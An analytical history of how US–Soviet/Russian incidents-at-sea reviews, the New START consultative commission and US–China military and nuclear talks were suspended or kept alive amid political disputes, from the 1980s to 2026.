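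That year's navy review was to be in Washington. Weinberger did not cancel it, but ordered that it be strictly business, without social events or other informal activities. The Soviet government then cancelled its delegation's visit without a formal explanation. Joseph Reap, a State Department spokesman, said that both sides considered the talks important and would try to find another date. Because they had not agreed on a new date, the talks were frozen, although neither government seems to have meant the freeze to last.

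Weinberger made the American decision himself. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* reported that he had consulted neither Secretary of State George Shultz nor national security adviser Robert McFarlane, and that he had overridden the navy's protests. Its suggestion that he bypassed Shultz and McFarlane because he expected the Soviet reaction is speculation. The editorial had better support for saying that the linkage had gained nothing, since the United States had lost its meeting and still had no apology.

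Soviet officers came to Washington in 1981 for a shorter meeting with little entertainment, but the Soviet government refused such terms in 1985. The reason is not obvious. Washington had introduced the earlier restrictions over Afghanistan, a broader dispute between the two governments, whereas the 1985 restrictions were a penalty for a Soviet soldier's conduct. Accepting them might have looked like admitting fault. Blair's remark about the membership badge suggests another reason. The Soviet navy may have attended partly to be treated as an equal, and the dinners were part of that treatment.

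The accounts also differ on how openly Washington linked the restrictions to the Nicholson case. The news report says the Pentagon announced the restrictions as a direct result of the case. According to the editorial, the United States gave the Soviet government no official reason, and Weinberger explained himself only afterwards. The difference matters because a restriction with an announced political purpose is harder to accept than a plain change of schedule, but the two reports do not establish which account is correct.

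Cifrino's 1980 argument would not have stopped Weinberger. The agreement requires an annual meeting but not a dinner, so he could make the visit unattractive without violating its terms.

It is unclear when the talks resumed, but the navies were holding reviews again by 1988, the year Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea. It is also unclear whether they ever made up the missed review. They called their 2012 meeting the 40th, but the surviving counts from the 1980s differ by one, so that number is consistent with either possibility.

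The rules appear to have outlasted the quarrel. FAS quotes Lehman as saying in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

### After Crimea

The two navies met in Russia in November 2013. In early March 2014, as Russia seized Crimea, the Pentagon suspended military contacts with Moscow. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Puts Military-to-military Activities With Russia on Hold* (2014) lists exercises, bilateral meetings, port visits and planning conferences among the suspended activities. Pentagon press secretary John Kirby acknowledged in the same statement that such contacts helped reduce the risk of military miscalculation.

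The next navy review took place in June 2015, nineteen months after the previous one. The suspension of bilateral meetings is the most likely reason for the gap, although Kirby's list did not single out the navy review. If so, the review stopped because the suspension covered bilateral meetings in general, and perhaps nobody decided to stop this one in particular.

The gap came at a bad time. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* reports that the European Leadership Network, a think tank, had counted almost 40 potentially dangerous encounters between Russian and Western forces by November 2014. The US Navy had increased its Black Sea visits from a handful a year to nearly one a month, according to Stars and Stripes' *Russian, American naval officials discuss safety at sea*. On 30 May 2015, by the American account, a Russian jet flew within ten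 feet of an American reconnaissance aircraft over the Black Sea.

The 2015 meeting lasted one day, at the American naval base in Naples. Vice Admiral James Foggo, deputy commander of US naval forces in Europe, called it productive and gave no details. The reviews then became annual again. The next was in Moscow on 8 June 2016, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. The navies met in Newport on 25 July 2017, according to EU Reporter's *INCSEA Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas* (2017), and the U.S. Navy announced another Moscow review on 25 July 2018. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) records a meeting in Washington on 18 July. The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020, and the navies met again in 2021, according to DefenseMirror's *U.S., Russian Navies Discuss Air, Naval Interceptions*.

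These announcements name the subjects discussed, mainly interceptions of aircraft and encounters between ships, but no results, so we know that the body met but not whether it settled anything. A critic on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog thought it did not. He cited the dates of Russian encounters with two American carrier groups as evidence that the delegates had little influence over Russian forces and were merely fulfilling a requirement. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, was more sympathetic and called that spring's close passes "rare hiccups" in a 44-year-old accord. Both may be partly right. Officers can correct a careless pilot or a bad procedure, but they can do little about a close pass that their own government ordered as a warning.

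There is less evidence about the signals and messages. None of the activities the Pentagon listed in 2014 involved ship-to-ship signals or complaints through attachés, neither of which requires a meeting. American navy officials told Stars and Stripes in 2015 that most encounters were routine, with Russian ships and aircraft watching from a distance. This suggests that crews still mostly followed the rules, but it does not show that they exchanged every signal and notice.

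Even less is documented about the period after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Writing that May, Winkler expected no celebration of the fiftieth anniversary and thought the war could justify withdrawing from agreements of this kind, but he treated the 1972 agreement as still in force. The latest review with a firm date took place in 2021. The reviews may have continued, since the navies announce them in brief statements that are easy to miss, but the available record does not show that they did.

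### How much the officers explain

The usual explanation for the agreement's long life is that professional sailors worked on a shared danger away from publicity. Smith says the negotiation went quickly because the talks were practical and stayed out of the political limelight. According to a review of Winkler's book that Khabarhub reposted, Winkler stresses that complaints went through naval attachés rather than diplomats, and he considers this channel and the annual meetings essential to the agreement's durability. Blair likewise found the sessions short, businesslike and free of ideology.

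This explains why the meetings were useful, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why they took place. In 1980 the admirals themselves leaned towards postponement, and a lawyer talked the Pentagon out of it. In 1985 the navy wanted to keep the normal arrangements and Weinberger overruled it. In 2014 the suspension of all military contacts included these talks, despite the officers' shared interest in avoiding collisions and an increase in dangerous encounters.

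Low publicity doesn't seem to have been decisive either. Lehman praised the talks at a news conference in 1983, and Foggo discussed the Naples meeting with reporters, without apparent harm.

The reviews of the early 1980s needed political approval from the White House or the defence secretary, who attached conditions. By shortening the meeting and dropping the tours, Washington could show displeasure and still use the meeting to complain about dangerous manoeuvres. This compromise lasted from 1980 until at least 1983 and depended on the Soviet government tolerating it.

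## The New START commission from Crimea to the treaty's expiry, 2014–2026

The navy reviews lapsed after Russia seized Crimea in March 2014. But the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the US–Russian body that handled implementation of the New START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, kept to its timetable, meeting in Geneva about twice a year through the annexation and the war in eastern Ukraine that followed. It never met again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, although the treaty had almost four years left.

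### The duty to meet

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could check the other's numbers through 18 on-site inspections a year, data updates every six months, and notifications when missiles or launchers moved or changed status.

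The commission's rules gave either government few grounds for refusing to meet. According to *New START ABA*, the American government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, a session had to take place if either side asked for one, and either side could put any question within the commission's authority on the agenda. The commission worked confidentially and had broad authority to resolve compliance questions, decide whether a new kind of weapon fell under the treaty, and change detailed procedures without a formal amendment.

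The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) cites the rule that the commission hold at least two sessions a year unless the parties agreed otherwise, so neither government could lawfully reduce the number alone. If either side requested a session, it had to be held no later than 45 days after the proposed start date.

### The record after Crimea

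The delegations were in Geneva when the Crimean crisis began. On 28 February 2014, a day after Russian soldiers without insignia seized the regional parliament in Crimea, the two commissioners signed their yearly decision on telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. According to the Pentagon's list of these decisions, they signed another in February 2015 and one each April from 2016 to 2019.

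Each decision was small, since the two sides agreed to exchange data on only one launch apiece and the treaty allowed up to five. But the sessions had a practical result, because the exchange could not take place without both signatures. The treaty originally required the telemetry discussion within the first 65 days of the year, and the commission later extended this to 120 days. It probably agreed to the extension in the two years after Crimea, because the signings moved from February to April in 2016.

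The session numbers rule out a freeze in the commission's meetings. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* place the sixth session in November 2013, and Defense Daily dates the 13th to March and April 2017. Four of the seven sessions after the sixth produced the telemetry decisions of 2014 to 2017, which leaves one session for each autumn in between. TASS (2019), the Russian state news agency, reported the 17th session in April 2019, which also fits two sessions a year.

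Official statements about these sessions usually mention only "practical issues", but the plenary statement from November 2013 gives an example. Inspectors had to be able to read each missile's identifying number "directly on" the launcher. The delegates agreed that on a submarine, a sign attached to a stand or cone beside the hatch would be enough.

The commission had less success with a dispute about American conversions. The United States had modified 56 missile launchers on its Trident submarines and 41 B-52H bombers so that they would no longer count under the treaty. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm that the changes were effective. The dispute mattered because the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers in March 2023, and adding the 97 disputed items would have put it well over the limit. The United States replied that it had exhibited the converted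 items and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed. After Crimea, the commission still agreed on procedures, but it left its most important compliance dispute unresolved.

By contrast, Russia stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna, where members of the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe discussed compliance with its limits on tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons. Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty in December 2007 but kept attending the group until 11 March 2015, when it asked Belarus to represent its interests there. The Russian foreign ministry said that taking part had become pointless politically and practically, and too expensive.

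Russia left the conventional forces treaty's consultative group a year after annexing Crimea, but the annexation probably doesn't fully explain the decision. By 2015 Russia was no longer supplying data under that treaty, and the United States and its allies had stopped sending theirs to Russia in 2011, so Moscow had little to lose by leaving. New START still gave Russia American data and access to American bases. That Russia treated the two bodies differently in the same period suggests that the New START commission survived because both governments valued what the treaty provided, rather than because Moscow had a general policy of protecting arms control from political disputes.

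### From the pandemic to the invasion

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of Covid-19, and the commission stopped meeting too. Neither side treated the interruption as political, and in February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years. The commission held its 19th and last session in Geneva in October 2021, its first since the pandemic began.

When Russia invaded Ukraine four months later, there had been no inspections for nearly two years, and the commission had met only once in that time. This probably made the breakdown easier, because a government attracts less attention by declining to restart a routine than by stopping one. For several months, each side could also attribute the delay to the pandemic.

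At first the commission seemed likely to survive. Washington responded to the invasion by suspending a separate strategic stability dialogue, in which the two governments had been discussing what might follow New START, but it did not suspend the commission. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* reports that on 8 March 2022 Alexander Darchiyev, a department director at the Russian foreign ministry, said Moscow was preparing for the commission's spring session. That session did not take place.

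The exchanges that required no meeting continued. Wan, in *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, records that both sides exchanged data in March and September 2022 and gave notice of missile launches. Russia gave notice even of the first test of its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, that April. The total number of notifications under the treaty rose from 23,609 on 7 April 2022 to 25,449 on 1 February 2023, an increase of 1,840 in ten months of war, or about six a day.

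Inspections broke down first. The United States decided in June not to renew the pause on them, and on 8 August it gave notice that it intended to inspect a Russian site. Russia promptly exempted all its facilities under a treaty clause allowing temporary exemptions. It argued that Western visa rules and flight restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, and that only the Americans would therefore benefit if inspections resumed.

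Unequal access would have been a fair complaint under a treaty that depended on reciprocity, but American officials said that Russian inspectors had the visas they needed and could travel on their own aircraft, which had usable routes, or on commercial flights. Russia did not test these claims. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) notes that Moscow had not announced an inspection team since 25 February 2020. The Americans also objected that the exemption clause applied to particular conditions at particular sites, not to a whole country. The commission was a suitable place to discuss all these questions, and in the autumn the two governments arranged a session to do so.

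### The session planned for Cairo

The commission could not meet in its usual place because Switzerland had joined the sanctions against Russia and Moscow no longer considered it neutral, according to Bloomberg's *Russia, US Put Off First Arms-Treaty Talks Since Ukraine War* (2022). Changing the venue may have taken some time, but the two governments still arranged a session in Cairo for 29 November to 6 December 2022.

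On 28 November, the day before the session was due to start, the United States announced that Russia had "unilaterally postponed" it and had promised to propose new dates. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible* (2022) says Russia gave notice that same day, while a law journal article, *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), says it did so four days before the start. Both would be right if Russia sent word on the Friday and the news became public on the Monday, but this is a guess.

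On 29 November, Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said that Moscow had made the decision "at the political level". Associated Press' *Russia says nuclear talks with U.S. delayed amid differences, tension over Ukraine* (2022) reports his complaint that the Americans wanted to discuss only inspections and had refused to address Russia's questions about how weapons were counted. He also said that the war had influenced the decision, because arms control "can't be immune to what is happening around".

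His complaint about the agenda has some support. Lee's *U.S. says Russia abruptly postponed resumption of arms control talks* (2022) reports that three weeks earlier the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, had said the session would deal only with the inspection process and not with Ukraine. However, the State Department replied in *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) that all of Russia's topics were on the Cairo agenda. The commission's rules entitled Russia to put them there, whatever Price had told reporters. Russia could not make the Americans say anything new about their converted launchers, but it would have learned more about their position by going to Cairo than by staying at home.

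Ryabkov's remark about immunity resembles Nixon's 1969 argument for linkage, but Ryabkov was explaining why Russia would miss a meeting that a treaty required.

Ryabkov said this was "not a cancellation, but a postponement". The next day his ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, blamed the "extremely negative situation" in relations. She had also said that Moscow expected the United States to create the conditions for a session in 2023. Neither government announced another date, so in practice the commission froze in November 2022. This was not obvious at the time, when Andrey Baklitskiy, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said that the treaty was not in immediate danger but that the decision "does spell trouble", according to Meduza's *At last minute, Moscow postpones planned consultations with Washington*.

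The 45-day deadline, counted from 29 November, passed in January 2023. By then Moscow was refusing to reschedule the session because of US statements and actions over Ukraine. On 31 January the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by blocking inspections and by failing to hold the session in time. It pointed out that the treaty did not excuse a missed session for the reasons Russia had given.

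Russia answered on 8 February by openly linking compliance to its wider dispute with the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* quotes the foreign ministry as saying that any concession on compliance would be inappropriate "until Washington reviews its hostile policy towards Russia". The commission's confidentiality and technical agenda did not help, because Russia objected to meeting the United States at all while Washington supported Ukraine.

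### Russia's suspension of the treaty

President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing from it, and Russia gave formal notice on 28 February. The treaty had no provision for suspension, so the foreign ministry relied on general treaty law. It claimed that the United States had committed a material breach, chiefly through the disputed conversions, and that circumstances had changed fundamentally since 2010 because Washington was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat".

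Moscow also objected to Ukrainian attacks on strategic bomber bases that were subject to inspection under the treaty, and alleged that the United States had helped with equipment and intelligence. Russia called American requests to inspect such sites "openly cynical" (quoted in Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*).

A Russian officer could understandably object to showing Americans around an airfield that Ukraine had just attacked, if the Americans had helped with the attack. But this is a stronger argument against inspections than against meetings, since a session in a third country would not have taken anyone onto a Russian base. The timing does not fit the Cairo decision either. Russia's defence ministry reported the first drone attacks on two of the bomber bases on 5 December 2022, a week after Moscow called off the session. The attacks may well have influenced the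 suspension in February.

American arms deliveries are a more consistent explanation, because Russian officials complained about support for Ukraine throughout. Putin later said that Russia would resume implementation only if that support ended and France and Britain joined arms control talks. Bugos quotes Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who thought that Russia had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage against American help for Ukraine, without success. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, said that the suspension only reinforced the importance of supporting Ukraine. Washington wanted inspections and meetings, but not enough to abandon Ukraine for them, and critics of linkage had found the same weakness in American policy in the 1970s.

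The United States rejected the suspension as legally invalid. It denied having breached the treaty, said the war was no valid reason for failing to comply, and told Russia in a diplomatic note on 14 March that it remained bound. Russia had also stopped sending notifications on the day it gave formal notice, without the usual three-month wait. Unlike the war, the claim about conversions was a relevant kind of ground, because it concerned the treaty's own limits. No outside body could rule on it, and Russia would not attend the commission that could have examined it.

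That March the United States proposed an emergency session. Russia promptly refused, citing the suspension.

### The American countermeasures

Washington responded by suspending some of its own obligations as a countermeasure, rather than leaving the treaty or continuing to carry it out alone. It warned Russia in advance and said it would reverse each step if Russia returned to compliance.

On 30 March 2023, the United States withheld its six-monthly data update after confirming that Russia would not send one. In May it published its overall totals in the interest of transparency, but these were only a small part of the information it had withheld from Russia. On 1 June it stopped sending the treaty's notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers. It also revoked Russian inspectors' visas, cancelled the standing clearances for their aircraft and announced that it would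 provide no telemetry.

American officials gave two purposes for these measures. One was to persuade Russia to comply, but it did not. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*, American and Russian officials had been in contact in the last week of May, and a State Department official said Moscow had "refused to change their current course". The other purpose, described by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, was to deny Russia the benefits of a treaty it would not carry out. The countermeasures achieved that, but they also ended the last regular flow of information under New START itself.

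The United States left the commission out of its countermeasures. It kept its offer to meet open, and in the 2025 report it blamed Russia alone for the missed sessions. Keeping the offer open was sensible, because a US boycott would have weakened its complaint and gained it nothing.

American officials were less consistent about linkage in general. In June 2023 Sullivan offered Russia arms control talks without preconditions, and Moscow eventually declined. In January 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*, White House official Pranay Vaddi complained that Russia had "linked other politics to arms control" in a way not seen since the Cold War. Yet the United States had suspended the strategic stability dialogue over the invasion. Treating the dialogue differently from the commission is defensible, since the dialogue concerned future agreements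 and the commission was an obligation under an existing one. But Vaddi was complaining about Russia's refusal to open new talks, and the American record on such talks was not very different.

### What continued without the commission

Both governments continued to notify each other before launching long-range missiles. They could do this because a separate US–Soviet agreement from 1988 also requires notice of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missile launches. The Russian foreign ministry promised to continue these notifications in the statement that explained the suspension, and the State Department made a similar commitment when it announced its countermeasures in June. The department also said it would keep giving notice of major strategic exercises under a 1989 agreement.

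| Routine | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Refused from June 2023 |
| Commission sessions | Refused from November 2022 | Willing to attend |
| Treaty notifications | Stopped 28 February 2023 | Stopped 1 June 2023 |
| Six-monthly data updates | Stopped March 2023 | Stopped March 2023 |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Continued | Continued |
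| Treaty limits on weapons | Promised to observe | Promised to observe |

The launch notices lasted partly because each side wants to avoid mistaking a test for an attack, and the war made such a mistake more dangerous. In April 2023 Russia tested an intercontinental missile from Kapustin Yar, and about a week later the United States tested a Minuteman III. A government can also send a launch notice without appearing to reward the other side.

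There is less evidence of the notices in later years. Around the beginning of 2024, Russia said it was still sending them. In November 2024, when Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, the Pentagon said Moscow had given notice shortly beforehand through the nuclear risk reduction channel. New START's expiry in 2026 did not by itself end the 1988 agreement, but public statements do not establish whether the notices continued afterwards.

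The dispute about Russia's warheads shows that launch notices could not replace the commission. In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department told Congress in January 2025 that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout the previous year. It had high confidence that there was no large violation but thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number at times.

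An excess of that size could arise from routine work, for instance if a submarine returned from maintenance with its missiles before another went in. The commission would have been a good place to ask about it. The Americans instead raised their concern through other contacts, and as late as December 2024 Russia replied that it intended to observe the limits but would not discuss the matter or provide information. The State Department acknowledged that data and inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty. They would still have given the department a baseline. Without one, it reported a possible violation that it could not confirm or rule out.

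### Expiry

By the treaty's last year, some Americans had concluded that it was not worth preserving. Dodge (2025) argued in *Next Steps in Arms Control* that the United States and its allies would do better to respond in ways that helped defeat Russia in Ukraine than to prioritize a failed agreement. In a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and others said that New START no longer advanced meaningful arms control with Russia (Mast 2026). Both documents cited Russian violations as evidence. The freeze probably weakened the case for keeping the treaty, because supporters have trouble defending a treaty when they cannot show that the other side is complying.

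Before New START expired, Russia proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year. *State Department Official*, a report on the website Antiwar.com, says that the United States did not accept. Keeping to the limits would not by itself have brought back inspections or the commission.

The commission's legal basis lapsed when New START expired on 5 February 2026, because the protocol that set out its duties was in force only as long as the treaty was. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said afterwards that Russia would keep to the treaty's limits if the United States did. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said he knew of no informal agreement between the two governments to do so, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

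## US–China military and nuclear talks and their suspensions, 1998–2026

The United States and China have no treaty limiting their nuclear weapons, so they have never had a counterpart to the New START commission. Their closest equivalent is the series of meetings under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in which officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. China refused to hold these meetings in 2007 and 2022, both times because of disputes over Taiwan. In 2024 it kept them going but halted nuclear talks, again over Taiwan.

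### The 1998 maritime agreement

In March 1996 China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers. That December the Pentagon gave China a draft agreement, and Defense Secretary William Cohen signed the final text in Beijing in January 1998. Kan (2014) says in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a Congressional Research Service report, that the agreement only arranged meetings and had no rules of engagement or provision for communicating in a crisis. Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, said that Washington would have given it the same name as the US–Soviet naval agreement but wanted to avoid Cold War connotations. However, only the US–Soviet agreement listed forbidden manoeuvres.

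Delegates to the early meetings therefore had few obligations to check, so they worked on common procedures. In 2000 they reviewed a joint study of navigational safety. In 2006 they agreed on communication protocols and planned a search and rescue exercise, which the two navies carried out that autumn after eight years of talks. The delegates had more rules to discuss after April 2014, when China and other Pacific navies approved a code for unplanned encounters at sea. That November, the United States and China also signed memoranda on behaviour during encounters and on notifying each other of major military activities.

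The main dispute was over American surveillance. China objects to foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, while the United States regards most of that zone as open to any navy. Chinese delegates kept raising this at meetings that the Americans wanted to reserve for safety. In 2005 the two sides began discussing policy disputes in a separate forum, which became the Defense Policy Coordination Talks the following year. Still, in February 2008 the Chinese side again proposed discussing policy differences at the maritime meetings.

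The table lists the main interruptions since 1998. A third forum, the Defense Consultative Talks, brought together more senior officials.

| Trigger | What stopped | What continued | When talks resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of China's Belgrade embassy, May 1999 | China suspended military contacts | A visit about air traffic control | January 2000, after eight months |
| Aircraft collision, April 2001 | United States restricted contacts | Maritime meetings | Senior talks in late 2002 |
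| Taiwan arms sales, autumn 2007 | China refused the October maritime meeting | Senior talks in December | Maritime meeting in February 2008, four months late |
| Taiwan arms sales, October 2008 | China called off several military meetings and nonproliferation talks | Other exchanges | February 2009, after nearly five months |
| Taiwan arms sales, January 2010 | China postponed some military exchanges and senior arms control meetings | Port visit, talks on missing servicemen | Maritime meeting in October, after more than eight months |
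| Taiwan arms sales, September 2011 | China postponed two visits and two exercises | Senior talks in December | No freeze in the main talks |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China stopped three military talks and five other channels | Occasional meetings of leaders and ministers | First military talks in January 2024, after 17 months |
| Taiwan arms sales, July 2024 | China halted arms control talks | Military talks | No second round by the end of 2025 |

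### Belgrade and Hainan

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American-led forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which they had mistaken for a military supply building. President Clinton apologised. China suspended military contacts and kept the US Navy out of Hong Kong until September. Despite the suspension, a Chinese delegation that included military officers toured American air traffic control facilities from 9 to 20 May. Kan does not explain why the visit went ahead, but it may have been because the subject was mostly civilian.

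In July Washington agreed to pay $4.5 million in compensation for the Chinese casualties. American officials went to Beijing in November to discuss resuming contacts, and a senior Chinese general came to Washington in January 2000. The maritime agreement's second plenary meeting took place that May and June, nearly two years after the first. This suspension differed from the later ones over Taiwan because American forces had killed people in China's embassy, which gave China a direct grievance.

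On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China detained its 24 crew members for 11 days. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had made a point of getting to know Chinese commanders. When a Chinese officer asked him in 1997 about the previous year's Taiwan crisis, he answered, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number". By 2001 he had the numbers, but after the collision neither the foreign ministry nor the military would answer or return his calls.

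This time Washington restricted contacts. A Pentagon memorandum of 30 April outlined a suspension, but the White House objected. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld instead approved contacts case by case. He ruled out ship visits and social events because "it really wasn't business as usual".

The maritime agreement was still available, and the two sides used it to hold a special meeting on Guam on 14 and 15 September 2001 about how to avoid another such collision. The American agenda included safe flight over the high seas and exclusive economic zones, and the right of damaged aircraft and ships to enter foreign territory in an emergency. A working group met in December. The agreement had been made for this kind of accident, but the special meeting came more than five months after the collision and two months after China had returned the plane. The meeting does not seem to have settled much,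 since the Americans later had trouble arranging further meetings, and by 2005 the maritime talks were at an impasse.

### Taiwan arms sales, 2007–2011

The United States sells weapons to Taiwan under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, and the president must notify Congress of major sales. These notifications are public, so China, which regards Taiwan as its own territory, can time its responses to them.

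In autumn 2007 China refused the annual maritime meeting, which dealt with practical ways to prevent accidents. In November it also turned away from Hong Kong an American aircraft carrier, as well as two minesweepers seeking fuel ahead of a storm. But the Defense Consultative Talks, which were more senior and political, went ahead in Washington on 3 December.

After a larger notification in October 2008, the Chinese military called off several meetings, and the Pentagon complained of "continued politicization". Defence policy talks resumed at the end of February 2009, but this evidently did not produce restraint at sea. Between 4 and 8 March, Chinese vessels and aircraft harassed two unarmed American surveillance ships in the Yellow Sea and the South China Sea. The two militaries had agreed to set up a hotline the year before, but Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not use it.

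President Obama notified Congress of five arms sales to Taiwan on 29 January 2010. The next day China said it would postpone some military exchanges and deputy ministers' meetings on security and arms control. It also threatened sanctions on American companies. Some contacts continued. In February Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he knew of no current activity that China had called off, and an American carrier visited Hong Kong that month. In April Chinese officers received an American official who worked on missing servicemen, and in May they received two senior American defence officials.

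But in June the Chinese military declined to host Gates. Kan suggests that arms sales may not have been the only reason. South Korea had just announced that North Korea had sunk one of its warships, and a visit by Gates would have been awkward for the Chinese government, which still supported North Korea.

By September 2010 the Chinese military wanted to resume all exchanges, and the maritime meeting took place in Honolulu that October. The Americans raised several unsafe manoeuvres by Chinese ships and aircraft. The Chinese delegates repeated their complaints about surveillance and denied that any collision could be an accident, because they would blame it solely on American operations. The session seems to have achieved little, since officers can agree on safer distances only if both sides accept that their own crews might make a mistake.

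China responded to the September 2011 notification by postponing an American admiral's visit, an army band's tour and two exercises, but it still hosted the Defense Consultative Talks that December. For a while, Beijing protested without disrupting the main meetings.

### American suspensions and legal limits

The United States began the longest interruption of military contacts in June 1989, when it suspended contacts and arms sales after the Chinese army killed pro-democracy demonstrators in Beijing. Congress wrote the sanctions into law in February 1990. The Clinton administration resumed contacts in autumn 1993, more than four years after the suspension.

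A US defence law of October 1999 still bars the Pentagon from any military contact that would "create a national security risk due to an inappropriate exposure" of the Chinese military to 12 areas, including nuclear operations, surveillance and advanced joint combat. Search and rescue and humanitarian activities are exempt. The Chinese military calls the law an obstacle to better relations. Admiral Robert Willard, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2010 that no exchange came close to being prohibited. The law therefore does not explain any of the missed maritime meetings, which covered basic safety and involved no sensitive equipment.

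In 2018 the United States also withdrew China's invitation to RIMPAC, a large naval exercise near Hawaii that China had first joined in 2014, over China's military build-up in the South China Sea. That same year Washington sanctioned General Li Shangfu for buying Russian weapons. After he became defence minister, China gave the sanctions as its reason for refusing a meeting.

### August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. On 5 August the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) announced eight measures in response. It said it was "canceling" a talk between theatre commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the maritime agreement's meetings, and "suspending" climate talks and cooperation on repatriating illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and counternarcotics.

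The different verbs are puzzling, since cancelling sounds more final than suspending. A US Air Force translation of the Chinese text, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022), renders the first item as a phone call between theatre leaders. China may therefore have meant to call off particular appointments but keep the arrangements behind them. It did not renounce the 1998 agreement, but it gave no date for another maritime meeting, so in practice the channel stopped operating.

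American officials suggested that Beijing had overreacted. China's foreign ministry replied that its measures were justified and not excessive, according to Wang (2022), in *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi*. On 8 August a defence ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, called the measures a "necessary warning to the provocations" of the United States and Taiwan, China Daily reported. None of the eight channels concerned American legislators' travel, so this was a clear case of linkage.

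Political contacts recovered before routine military contacts did. President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali in November 2022 and agreed to resume climate talks, and the two countries' defence ministers met in Cambodia the same month. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed its territory. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. In June China declined a meeting in Singapore between Austin and its new defence minister, Li Shangfu, because the United States had sanctioned Li in 2018.

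By then Pelosi was no longer speaker, but the freeze had continued. When a channel is frozen over one dispute, another is likely to arise before it can reopen.

### The return of military talks

Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks resumed in Washington in January 2024, and a maritime meeting followed in Honolulu in April, 20 months after China cancelled such meetings. The theatre commanders spoke in September 2024.

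The Pentagon said in October 2023 that Chinese pilots had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The freeze alone does not explain the increase, because the count began in autumn 2021, well before China stopped the talks. The freeze did remove the regular meeting at which officers could have discussed the cases, but it is doubtful that discussing them would have helped if the pilots were acting on orders.

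### The single round of arms control talks

The two governments had barely discussed nuclear weapons before 2023. At their 2006 summit, George W. Bush and Hu Jintao agreed to start a dialogue, and Washington invited the commander of China's missile forces to visit, but he declined to set a date. The two militaries held one round of talks on nuclear strategy in April 2008, and by August 2010 China had not agreed to another. Kan reports that the Chinese military apparently thought its nuclear deterrent depended partly on uncertainty, so it had a reason to avoid the subject even when relations were good.

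Arms control officials from both governments met in Washington on 6 November 2023, nine days before the summit. China then rejected an American offer of follow-up talks, according to Liang's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024). On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, attributed the refusal to repeated US arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for consultations (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024).

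Lin was answering a question about American officials who had accused China of refusing to talk, according to a Xinhua report in China Daily (2024). By then eight months had passed without a second round, so China may have decided against another meeting some time before July and given its reason only when asked.

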